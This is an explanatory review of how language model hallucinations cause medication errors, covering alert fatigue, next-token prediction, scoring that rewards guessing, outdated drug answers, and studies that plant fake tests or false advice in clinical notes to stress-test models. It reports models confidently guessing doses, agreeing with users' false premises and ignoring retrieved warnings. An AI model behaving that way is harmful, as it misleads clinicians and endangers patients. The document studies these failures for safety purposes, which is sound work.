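# Medication errors from language model hallucination in clinical decision support, and their effect on clinicians' trust

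## Medication errors, drug decision support and the meaning of trust

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, runs on one. Many doctors and pharmacists now ask such models questions about drugs, such as what dose suits a patient with failing kidneys or whether two medicines interact. Sometimes the answer contains the wrong drug or dose but reads as fluently as a correct one.

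Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice or warnings about a patient's care while they are still making the decision. It is older than language models, and clinicians have a long record of ignoring it. The evidence is mixed on the common assumption that language models' errors will drive clinicians away. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) write in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* that repeated false output often breeds skepticism among health professionals, who then rely on the tools less. Errors that clinicians notice do lower their trust sharply, but clinicians often act on the errors they miss.

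### One prescription from order to follow-up

The usual definition of a medication error comes from a US body, the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). Its *About Medication Errors* defines one as "any preventable event that may cause or lead to inappropriate medication use" or harm to a patient, while the medicine is in the control of a professional, patient or consumer. The definition includes errors that hurt nobody, because of the word "may", but excludes a first, unforeseeable allergic reaction to a well-chosen drug, which is not preventable.

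When a child needs liquid amoxicillin/clavulanate, a penicillin antibiotic, at 2.5 mL three times a day, errors can occur at several stages. At prescribing, the doctor can choose the wrong drug, perhaps because the child is allergic to penicillin, or write the wrong dose. At dispensing, the pharmacy can pick the wrong strength or print the wrong label. El Mouwfi and Wick (2025), in *Patient Safety*, a training course for pharmacists, describe a case in which the label for this prescription read 5 mL, and the mother came back because the bottle ran out too soon. At administration, a parent or nurse can skip a dose or give it to the wrong child. At monitoring, the last stage, the error is usually an omission, such as not checking for side effects or not lowering the dose for a patient whose kidneys clear the drug slowly.

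A language model could give advice at any of these stages, but prescribing matters most. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) attributes 70 percent of the errors that lead to an adverse event to this stage.

Many errors are caught before they reach the patient. In another of El Mouwfi and Wick's cases, a pharmacist picks up Billy's prescription for a customer, but her colleague greets the customer as Charlie and she swaps it in time. The course calls this a near miss. NCC MERP grades events from A (circumstances that could cause an error) to I (an error that ends in death). Harm to the patient begins at category E and increases through I.

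### Alerts that fire from a table

Older drug decision support software checks each new order against a human-written list of forbidden drug pairs, maximum doses and allowed uses, and shows an alert if the order breaks a rule. The same order always sets off the same alert, and a pharmacist can look up the rule that triggered it.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied such a system at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. In April 2024 the hospital's pharmacists revised one line of the table, the dose rule for mometasone (a steroid nasal spray) in children aged 3 to 11. Before the change the system flagged two to four mometasone doses a month. In May it flagged 3,022. One bad rule in this design can miss thousands of prescriptions, but people can find the rule and fix it.

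A language model has no written rule to inspect. It generates a new answer each time, and Roustan and Bastardot (2025) warn in *The Clinicians' Guide to Large Language Models* that the content may vary considerably when a clinician repeats an identical question. But it can process a page of free-text notes that no rule anticipated. This is partly why Ong and colleagues tested language models as a replacement for rule-based alerts, since rules that take little account of the individual patient produce many irrelevant warnings.

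When alerts are too frequent or too often irrelevant, clinicians may develop alert fatigue and dismiss them without weighing them. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled the research on drug-interaction alerts and found that clinicians overrode 79.8 percent of them. Override rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent.

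Overriding an alert is sometimes reasonable. The publisher Pharmaceutical Press cites a US analysis of 279,476 prescriptions that had triggered alerts. The alerts probably prevented 402 adverse drug effects, about one for every 700 prescriptions, and 49 of these were potentially serious. A doctor who overrides an alert will therefore usually see no harm result. But overriding can become a habit, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how clinicians then overlook true warnings along with false ones.

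A high override rate doesn't by itself prove alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one had a working definition of alert fatigue. They reason that fatigued clinicians should dismiss every type of alert at a similar rate. In one study they discuss, override rates varied a good deal by type, and interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the most overrides in total. That looks more like misjudgment or badly designed alerts than fatigue. Ray and colleagues would measure fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from a known baseline.

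Whether an alert requires a response also seems to matter. In Shanghai, doctors could ignore a "reminder" and send the prescription anyway, and such reminders stopped 517 of 52,146 prescriptions, or 1 percent. A "warning" required them to revise the order or write down a reason, and 54 percent of those prescriptions were not sent. The comparison is imperfect because the two alert levels may have covered different kinds of problem. Even so, the 1 percent figure is hard to take as evidence that doctors weighed each reminder.

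Drug alerts typically err by warning unnecessarily, and the doctor can see when this happens. When a language model makes an error, it appears in an answer the doctor asked for, and a wrong dose looks just like a right one.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is model output that is false or unsupported by the evidence but that the model presents as fact. Researchers define the term differently. Kim and colleagues, for example, count any misleading medical content. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) reviewed 21 sources and concluded that there is no agreed definition, which makes hallucination rates hard to compare across studies. A broad definition also groups together errors that a clinician would catch in different ways.

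The most obvious hallucination is a drug that doesn't exist. Kim and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that recommends "Penmerol." A clinician can catch this error within seconds by searching any drug reference.

Omissions are hard to catch because they leave no false sentence to look up. Suppose a model recommends warfarin, a blood thinner, at a reasonable dose but leaves out the regular blood tests that keep the drug safe. Every statement in the answer is true, so only a reader who already knows about the tests will notice they are missing. Omissions may well be common. Heydari and Alavi cite a comparison of eight AI systems on clinical pharmacy problems in which 75 percent of the models overlooked contraindications, the reasons a particular patient must not have a drug.

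A language model can give outdated information that was once correct. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) recounts that over-the-counter remedies for insomnia and anxiety often contained bromide salts early in the twentieth century, and that the US Food and Drug Administration eliminated this use between 1975 and 1989. If a model suggested bromide for insomnia today, plenty of old text could support the suggestion. Checking the source's date catches this kind of error.

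A model can also misread a source that is current and correct, and give an answer that contradicts it. In another of Kim and colleagues' examples, the patient's notes record a severe penicillin allergy and the model recommends amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. This error matters especially for retrieval tools, which search for documents and use a model to answer from them with citations. A genuine citation shows the clinician where to look, but the cited document may not support the dose in the answer.

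Some apparent errors are sound judgments that experts dispute. One hospital may start gentamicin, an antibiotic, at 5 mg per kilogram of body weight and another at 7. Ong and colleagues note that dosing varies between regions and institutions, so an assessor from the second hospital could mark the first hospital's dose as a mistake. Error rates based on one expert's marking therefore deserve some suspicion.

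The US standards agency NIST prefers "confabulation" to "hallucination," and a footnote in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) records the complaint that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software. "Confabulation" may be open to the same complaint. In psychiatry, as *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* explains, confabulations are false memories that fill gaps, and the people who produce them typically believe them. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the word more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random number that starts the computation. In its example, a model asked repeatedly for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes named KRAS G12D. By that definition,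 a model that gave the same wrong target every time because it had learned it from faulty text would not be confabulating.

### Why counting errors does not measure harm

Pharmacies track a medication error rate, the number of errors divided by the number of doses. In El Mouwfi and Wick's example, a hospital with 50 errors in 100,000 doses has a rate of 0.05 percent. The rate counts every error equally, and most tests of language models score answers the same way.

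An error count gives equal weight to mistakes of very different severity. Describing a white tablet as pale yellow counts as one error, and so does giving an insulin dose of 50 units to a patient who needs 5, which can kill. The color mistake can matter too, since patients sometimes discover a dispensing error because their pills look different from last time. But a model that makes twenty mistakes like the tablet color is safer than a model that makes one like the insulin dose.

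Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tries to build the difference into the score. The method searches an answer for language that could do damage if someone acted on it, such as doses, instructions to stop a drug, or mentions of insulin and blood thinners. Each phrase carries a weight that reflects how bad the result might be, and the score is

risk score = (sum of the weights of the phrases found) ÷ (1 + log(1 + length of the answer)).

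The division keeps answers from scoring high merely because they are long. Doshi put 200 invented patient questions to three small models from one family. An instruction to start, stop or change a treatment appeared in 31 percent of the largest model's answers and 2.5 percent of the middle one's. These models are old and weak, so little can be inferred from them about current products. Doshi acknowledges that the method ignores whether the advice is correct, so "stop taking it" scores the same whether stopping is right or wrong. The score measures how much is at stake in an answer, and a clinician still has to judge whether the answer is wrong.

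The NCC MERP index grades errors by what happened to the patient, not by how dangerous the advice was. If a pharmacist catches a tenfold insulin overdose before it leaves the pharmacy, the error falls into a no-harm category, even though the advice behind it could have killed the patient.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

Whether clinicians catch a wrong dose depends on how they treat the tool that suggested it. Trust is a clinician's attitude that the tool will help in an uncertain situation, and researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating. Reliance is what the clinician does with the advice, measured by whether he or she follows it. Trust and reliance can differ. A tired resident may rate a tool 3 out of 10 and still copy its dose, while a pharmacist who rates it 9 may look up every number.

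People can rely on automated advice too much or too little, and NIST lists both among the risks of generative AI. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, even when it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an automated adviser after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. Negativity bias, in which one error lowers trust more than one correct answer raises it, helps explain algorithm aversion.

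Patients need clinicians to show appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A hypothetical example shows how this differs from simply trusting a tool less. Suppose a tool answers 100 dosing questions and gets 90 right. A doctor who follows every answer orders 10 wrong doses. A second doctor, wary after an earlier mistake, rejects 10 answers at random. On average, she discards nine right answers and one wrong one, and still orders nine wrong doses. A third doctor rejects only the 10 wrong answers. The second and third doctors both followed 90 answers, so they would look the same in a study that reports only how often doctors follow the advice. Override rates for alerts have the same defect. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers also have to know which advice was wrong.

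### The man who replaced salt with bromide

All of this assumes that the model's advice reaches the patient through a clinician. In the best-known case of poisoning after drug-like advice from a chatbot, the patient consulted the chatbot directly. Eichenberger and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man, with no psychiatric history, who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

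On his first day in the hospital, he began to hallucinate and tried to escape, and the staff placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood test showed an oddly high chloride level because the common laboratory method measures bromide as chloride. The doctors diagnosed bromism with help from poison control specialists. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per liter, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3. He recovered over three weeks.

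Eichenberger and colleagues had no access to the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so what it told him remains unknown. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the response included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about the purpose. They suspect that the man had read about a substitution meant for something like cleaning. If he received a similar answer, it was closer to an omission than to a hallucination, because it was true in some settings but lacked the warning that a person planning to eat bromide would need.

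A doctor or pharmacist who read that answer would very probably have stopped at the word "bromide." The case is therefore good evidence about advice to patients but poor evidence about advice to clinicians, who are trained to assess the answer and have a duty to check it. OpenAI's terms make a similar distinction. In 2025 a spokesperson referred Live Science, for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, to terms under which the company's services were not for diagnosing or treating any condition. The terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare, as they appear in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, allow its use in decisions about patients, with instructions to verify the information and "exercise independent professional judgment."

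## How a language model produces a wrong drug or dose

Suppose a doctor asks a language model for the dose of enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, for a patient with a clot and severely impaired kidneys. The usual treatment dose is 1 mg per kilogram of body weight every 12 hours. Because the kidneys clear the drug, this patient should get the same dose every 24 hours. A model that writes "12" instead of "24" doubles the daily dose of a drug whose main danger is bleeding. This example is simple because the error is a single number, though current models probably get the question right, since standard drug references give the adjustment.

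### From the question to the number

Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a long drug name may take several. The model receives these tokens rather than individual letters. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK," which it processes in pieces such as D/EEP/SEE/K. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. A dose such as 0.125 mg can also span several tokens, and the model then produces the decimal piece by piece.

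The model then calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Roustan and Bastardot tell clinicians that this calculation considers only the previous token, which is a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the correct form. The probability of a whole text is

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁),

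where each w is a token and the bar means "given." Each token depends on everything before it, so a kidney test result forty words back can still change the dose. Older programs did have the limitation that Roustan and Bastardot describe, or nearly. A trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, used only the previous two words. It could not tell whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind," because the last two words are the same for a man.

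In an invented example, a model has written "1 mg/kg every" and gives "24" a probability of 70 percent, "12" 25 percent and all other tokens 5 percent. Chat products commonly draw the next token at random in proportion to these probabilities, so about a quarter of the doctors who ask will read "12." Developers can lower a setting called temperature so that the model nearly always picks the most likely token, and then almost every doctor will read "24." But if "12" had the highest probability, the same setting would give almost every doctor the wrong dose, and asking again would not reveal the error.

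Once the model produces a number, later tokens depend on it. After an incorrect "12," the model might continue with "hours by subcutaneous injection, with monitoring for signs of bleeding." That advice is sound and would fit the correct number equally well.

A wrong answer can read smoothly because a model can learn to write flawless sentences about a drug without learning its dose. Grammar, spelling and polite phrasing follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so models make few errors in them, but a particular dose may appear in only a handful of places. The model's prose also lacks the hesitations and misspelled drug names that hint to a doctor that a colleague is unsure.

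The doctor also never sees the 70 and 25 percent probabilities, which might have been useful. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, so answers they give a 70 percent probability are right about 70 percent of the time. Later training can make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated after its initial training and less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the answers they prefer.

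### Facts that few people write down

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust a model until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. False statements in that text can reappear in the model's answers, but Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model would make errors even if all of that text were true.

Their proof compares writing with sorting. Take a list of statements, half of them true and half of them plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can sort the list if we accept the statements to which it gives a high probability and reject the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for a calibrated model,

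error rate in writing ≥ about 2 × error rate in sorting.

When a subject has a pattern, as spelling does, a good model can tell correct from incorrect text almost perfectly, and the formula allows it to write almost perfectly too. Birthdays have no pattern, so a model can only guess a birthday that never appears in its training text. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

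"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses a method from the mathematician Alan Turing to estimate how many facts a model will get wrong. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's log are of species seen only once, the next bird has roughly a one in five chance of being a new species. Likewise, if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because each capital appears many times.

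A language model is more likely to produce a wrong dose when that dose rarely appears in its training text. The enoxaparin adjustment probably appears often, but the dose of a seldom-used antifungal for a child on dialysis may appear in one case report or in none.

The theorem fits doses less well than birthdays, however. In full, it sets this minimum:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2 ÷ (number of plausible wrong answers) − two further terms.

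Of the other two terms, one shrinks as the training text grows, and the other is small if the model is calibrated. The term that is divided by the number of wrong answers subtracts only about half a percentage point for a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers. A dosing question might have only eight plausible wrong answers, in which case the term subtracts 25 points. If 20 percent of the facts were seen once, the formula then no longer implies that the model must make errors.

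Doses also follow patterns. Many drugs need a lower dose in kidney failure, and a model that has learned this pattern can apply it to an unfamiliar drug. It will often be right, though it will be wrong about the exceptions. The rare-fact argument is therefore a good reason to expect more errors on unusual adjustments, but a hospital can't use it to predict how many.

A fact's rarity doesn't always explain why a model gets it wrong. Journal articles are cited repeatedly, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the neural network itself, which stores titles less reliably than a database would. A network could also store dose tables less reliably.

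### Why guessing pays

A model could avoid many of these errors by answering "I don't know." After pretraining, developers train it further to make it more helpful and less likely to state falsehoods, and they compare versions by test scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know." A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so it beats silence. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs 3 points. The same guess earns

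(0.2 × 1) − (0.8 × 3) = −2.2,

and silence, at 0, is much better. In general, if a wrong answer costs L points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above L ÷ (1 + L).

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above | Average score of a 20 percent guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 percent | 0.2 |
| 1 | 50 percent | −0.6 |
| 3 | 75 percent | −2.2 |
| 9 | 90 percent | −7.0 |

The 2025 paper pairs the 75 percent threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 version. A doctor who accepts a dose only if it is at least 99 percent likely to be right is in effect setting a penalty of 99 points.

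Exams for pharmacists often work like the first row. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) tested five models on 480 questions from China's pharmacist licensing exam. The prompt told the models to output only the letter of an answer, and an abstention would have scored zero. Most questions had five options, so a blind guess on a question with a single answer was worth 0.2 points on average. All five models passed. Kimi 2.6 scored 89.6 percent and ChatGPT 5.4 scored 72.5 percent. The models' weakest subject on average was drug regulation. These scores can't show how many right answers were lucky guesses, or whether the models would have declined to answer the questions they got wrong if they had been allowed to.

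General tests of language models have the same fault. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

They also showed that this scoring can penalize a method that reduces wrong answers. In the 2026 paper, they put 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models. They then had each model answer twice, compare its two answers, and abstain if the answers disagreed. With GPT-5, the scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 percent of all questions, while right answers fell from 49 to 42 percent. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the cautious version lower, though a clinician would surely prefer it.

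When Kalai and colleagues stated the penalty for errors in the question, the models abstained more but were still overconfident. At the equivalent of a 3-point penalty, all four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) scored below zero without the double check, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

This experiment shows that common scoring methods penalize cautious answers. It doesn't show that any company shelved a safer model because of a leaderboard, and developers can see error rates as well as accuracy. Three of the four people who wrote the 2025 paper worked at OpenAI, which has some interest in an explanation that blames tests for much of the problem. Human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so a model trained on their preferences can receive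 a higher reward for a plausible invention than for answering "I don't know."

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program could look up a fixed set of questions in a database, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer as hallucination, presumably including "I don't know", but the difference between a wrong dose and no dose matters to a prescriber.

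### Drugs that used to be the right answer

A model can also reproduce a well-documented fact that is no longer true. *Trust but Verify* (Osama, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 103 multiple-choice questions. The once-correct answer to each question is a drug that regulators have since banned, withdrawn or put under their strongest warning. One such drug is rofecoxib, a painkiller that left the market in 2004 because of its heart risks.

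The study tested five open models, including versions of Meta's Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The models chose the drug that used to be correct on 77 to 97 percent of the questions. The study's main error rate was higher, at 90 to 99 percent, apparently because it counts every definite recommendation that could not be verified as safe.

The test made these alarming rates hard to avoid. The prompt asked the model to explain why "the correct option" was correct and to finish by naming its letter, without offering a way to refuse. Some of the drugs may also still be legal to prescribe, since a strong warning does not ban a drug. The results show that the models' training favored the old answer, but they are weaker evidence of what the same models would recommend to a doctor who asked an open question.

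Osama and colleagues then built a checking system in which one model plays several roles:

1. A "clinician" proposes a drug.
2. An "extractor" picks out the name of the drug and the condition.
3. An "auditor" searches the web for bans, withdrawals and safety alerts.
4. If the auditor finds one, the clinician has to try again, up to three times. If no safe option turns up, the system declines to recommend anything.

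They report that this cut the error rate by about 53 percent, but that figure matches only the smallest fall in their results, which range from 53 to 63 percentage points. The error rate was still between 36 and 41 percent afterwards.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the auditing. Only the checking system was allowed to refuse, and Osama and colleagues didn't test a plain model with the same permission. They included no questions with a safe correct answer, so a system that refused everything would have had an error rate of zero. A hospital would need to know how often the auditor blocks appropriate drugs, because false alarms have undermined older alert systems.

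The web search probably matters more than the second opinion, because an auditor without outside information might well approve the same outdated drug. *MedHalu* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that language models are significantly worse than medical experts at detecting medical hallucinations, and sometimes worse than laypeople.

### False premises in the question

The phrase "the correct option" in the banned-drug prompt implied that one existed. Doctors also write prompts with false premises. A tired resident might ask for the maintenance dose of a drug whose name she has misremembered, or write that a patient tolerates penicillin when the chart records an allergy.

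Next-token prediction makes it easy for a model to give a dose for a drug that doesn't exist. Every token of the answer depends partly on the question. In most of the text a model learns from, a question about a drug's dose is followed by a dose, and rarely by a statement that the drug doesn't exist.

Training on human ratings can make the problem worse. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites research showing that raters prefer responses that agree with them. A model that learns from such ratings may correct its users less often than it should. Researchers have measured this weakness by planting invented details in clinical notes.

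The error is hard for a clinician to catch because the false part was in the clinician's own question, so checking the answer against the question will not reveal a contradiction.

### A correct source and a wrong answer

Retrieval should help with rare and outdated facts, because the model can answer from search results instead of relying on what it learned in training. But it still has to find the right part of those results and apply it correctly. A drug label may list a different dose for each level of kidney function, and the model must choose among them. It can also give an adult dose in an answer about a child and cite a real source for it. OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for doctors, has misapplied a source in at least one real case.

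A model's training can also override information it has just retrieved. Osama and colleagues put a few of their questions to commercial models with web search turned on. In one example, GPT-5.3 wrote that its search results described a drug as withdrawn, but selected it anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose oral bromfenac, an anti-inflammatory drug whose oral form is off the market, even though its response noted that the drug is now known mainly in another form. These are single examples from multiple-choice questions, so they don't provide an error rate.

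Kim and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem in their tests, where retrieval could be less effective if a model had difficulty reconciling the documents with what it had learned.

### Correct facts and faulty reasoning

A model can have every fact it needs and still calculate the wrong dose. Suppose an antibiotic's dose for children is 45 mg per kilogram per day, divided into two doses. A 10-kilogram child should get 450 mg a day, or 225 mg twice a day. A model might state the dose per kilogram, the child's weight and the number of doses correctly, then write "450 mg twice a day," which is twice the correct daily amount. A doctor who checked only the dose per kilogram would miss the error.

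Kim and colleagues found evidence that faulty reasoning is the larger problem in medicine. They tested 11 models on medical questions designed to bring out hallucinations. The median general-purpose model answered without hallucinating 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 51.3 percent for the median medical model. Google's medical model MedGemma scored between 28.6 and 61.9 percent. Physicians traced 64 to 72 percent of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning.

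The medical models did worse despite their extra training on medical text, which seems to conflict with the account based on rare facts. If missing facts were the main problem, that training should have helped. Kim and colleagues also found that prompting Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason step by step raised its score from 87.6 to over 97 percent. The prompt added no medical facts, so the model must already have had most of the facts it needed.

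The conflict is smaller than it looks, partly because medical models tend to be much smaller than the leading general ones, which may account for a good part of the gap. The kind of question also matters. Kim and colleagues had physicians mark up models' answers about published case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The tasks included putting events in order, interpreting laboratory results and suggesting a diagnosis. The case report supplies most of the facts for these tasks, so the remaining errors will naturally be errors of reasoning. A question about an obscure dialysis dose supplies almost none of the facts needed to answer it, so a missing fact is the more likely cause of an error. The 64 to 72 percent range therefore doesn't measure the share of dosing errors that come from bad reasoning.

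Kalai and colleagues' theory also covers causes of error other than rare facts, including models that are poorly suited to a task. They use letter counting as their example. DeepSeek-V3 failed at a letter-counting problem that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, reliably solves by spelling the word out and checking each letter. Some dose calculations are probably similar. For the child's antibiotic, writing out the daily total and then halving it makes the mistake easier to avoid.

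The two accounts suggest different remedies. Step-by-step reasoning can fix a bad calculation, but it can't supply a dose the model never learned. For that, the model needs to consult a reliable document or decline to answer. An unusual prescription may require both a rare fact and a calculation, and a model that calculates correctly from a guessed number can still reach a wrong dose.

### Results that newer models have overtaken

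Several of these numbers describe models that few clinicians would use today. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Improved Accuracy and Safety*, published in December 2025, found that hallucination rates in the models' reasoning averaged 35.3 percent for GPT-4 and 78.6 percent for Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Both models were already old by then, and the figures are now mainly of historical interest. The letter-counting failure is also outdated for reasoning models.

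Kim and colleagues' benchmark reflects the models available in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best it tested, and Google has since replaced that model more than once. The finding that general models beat medical ones may well still hold, but the two medians shouldn't be taken as current error rates. The error rates of 90 percent and above in the banned-drug study also shouldn't be taken as current, because they come from open models well behind the leading ones. That study's examples from GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are more recent but too few to show how common the problem is.

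The evidence on overconfidence is less outdated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page that summarizes the 2025 paper, reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons. But GPT-5 was still one of the four models that scored below zero in 2026 when wrong answers carried a heavy penalty. Models released since then may do better.

The argument about guessing applies however capable a model is, because some questions have no answer to find. If nobody has studied a drug in dialysis patients, a better model can't look up the dose or work it out reliably, but a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" will still reward it for naming one.

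## False details planted in clinical notes

Researchers can measure how often models accept a false premise by writing one into a patient's case and reading the answers. The best-known experiment of this kind was run at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) used 300 fictional cases that physicians had checked. Each contained one invented laboratory test, disease, or sign on examination or a scan. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign."

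The team gave the cases to six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and collected 5,400 answers. They scored an answer as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail, for instance by explaining what a high neurostatin level means. Without a warning in the prompt, the models did this in 50 to 82 percent of cases, and the average at default settings was 66 percent.

### From an invented test to a drug order

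None of the invented details was a drug or a dose, so accepting one is not yet a medication error, but it could lead to one. In a hypothetical case, a doctor gives a model the notes of a confused woman with a fever and asks for a diagnosis and a plan. The notes include an invented test result, "serum neurostatin 48 ng/mL (high)." The model writes that raised neurostatin is a marker of autoimmune inflammation of the brain and recommends 1 g of methylprednisolone, a steroid, by infusion each day for five days. The doctor places the order. If the woman has an infection, the steroid can weaken her immune response while the infection goes untreated.

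A pharmacist would struggle to catch this error. A gram a day is a usual dose for autoimmune inflammation of the brain, so the order matches the diagnosis. The only false detail is the blood test, which the order doesn't mention.

Omar and colleagues would have scored this answer as a hallucination as soon as the model explained neurostatin. Their scoring treats an answer that recommends a steroid the same as one that suggests repeating the test, and no clinician in the experiment acted on the answers. The 66 percent is the rate of accepting false details, and the rate of wrong drug orders would be lower by an unknown amount.

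Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, tried to measure a similar gap in orthodontics. They asked five models 100 questions, 45 of which contained an invented detail, such as a brace system that doesn't exist. Of the 500 answers, 89.8 percent contained a hallucination, most often a citation the researchers could not verify. Only 65 answers, or 13 percent, contained an error that could change a patient's treatment. Even if all 65 were answers to the questions with invented details, the rate for those questions would be 29 percent.

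That is far below 89.8 percent, but Allaf and Ozcan acknowledge that the line between the two depends on their own choices. Their rule for invented treatment protocols also passed any answer with a hedging phrase, so 13 percent may be too low.

### A one-line warning

Omar and colleagues also tested a simple remedy. Mount Sinai's press release, *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, describes it as a one-line reminder in the prompt that the information provided might be inaccurate. The reminder lowered the average hallucination rate from 66 to 44 percent. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling by more than half, from 53 to 23 percent. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said in the press release that the reminder cut errors "nearly in half," which overstates the average drop of one third.

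Setting the temperature to zero, which makes word choice less random, did not significantly improve the results. One would expect this if the most likely text after "serum neurostatin" is an explanation of neurostatin.

The warning may work partly by permitting the model to correct the user. *When helpfulness backfires* tested models with requests that rested on a false claim about drug names. Older GPT models complied with all 50 requests, even though they had the knowledge to recognize the mistake. When the prompt said they could refuse, the refusal rate rose above 60 percent.

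A hospital could easily add such a line to every question, and it probably should. But Omar and colleagues can't say how often the warning leads a model to flag true details as doubtful, because all their cases contained a false detail. The title of *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) goes on to state that weak checking of a question's assumptions "degrades general QA performance," meaning that ordinary answers get worse. Clinicians would soon ignore a model that queried a real but uncommon blood test on every ward round, as they do irrelevant drug alerts.

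### False advice in real discharge notes

The Mount Sinai team's second study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, moved from fictional cases to real documents. Two physicians took discharge notes from a research database of hospital records and inserted one false recommendation into each. In one note, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the false advice for patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus was to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms." The team also tested health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by physicians. The press release gives nine models and more than a million prompts, but Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* and a comment reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center both give 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

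Dennstädt reports that the models accepted the false statement in 46.1 percent of the discharge notes but only 8.9 percent of the Reddit posts. Klang's explanation is that the models respond more to a claim's wording than to its accuracy.

The comparison doesn't establish that, because the two sets contained different falsehoods. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* lists, for example, a claim about rectal garlic from the forum posts, and advice from the discharge notes to avoid citrus before laboratory tests and to dissolve a laxative in hot water to activate it. Presumably, people have debunked the garlic claim online many times, while hardly anyone has written about the laxative. The physicians' short cases also fit poorly with Klang's explanation, because the models accepted few of the falsehoods in them even though they too used clinical language.

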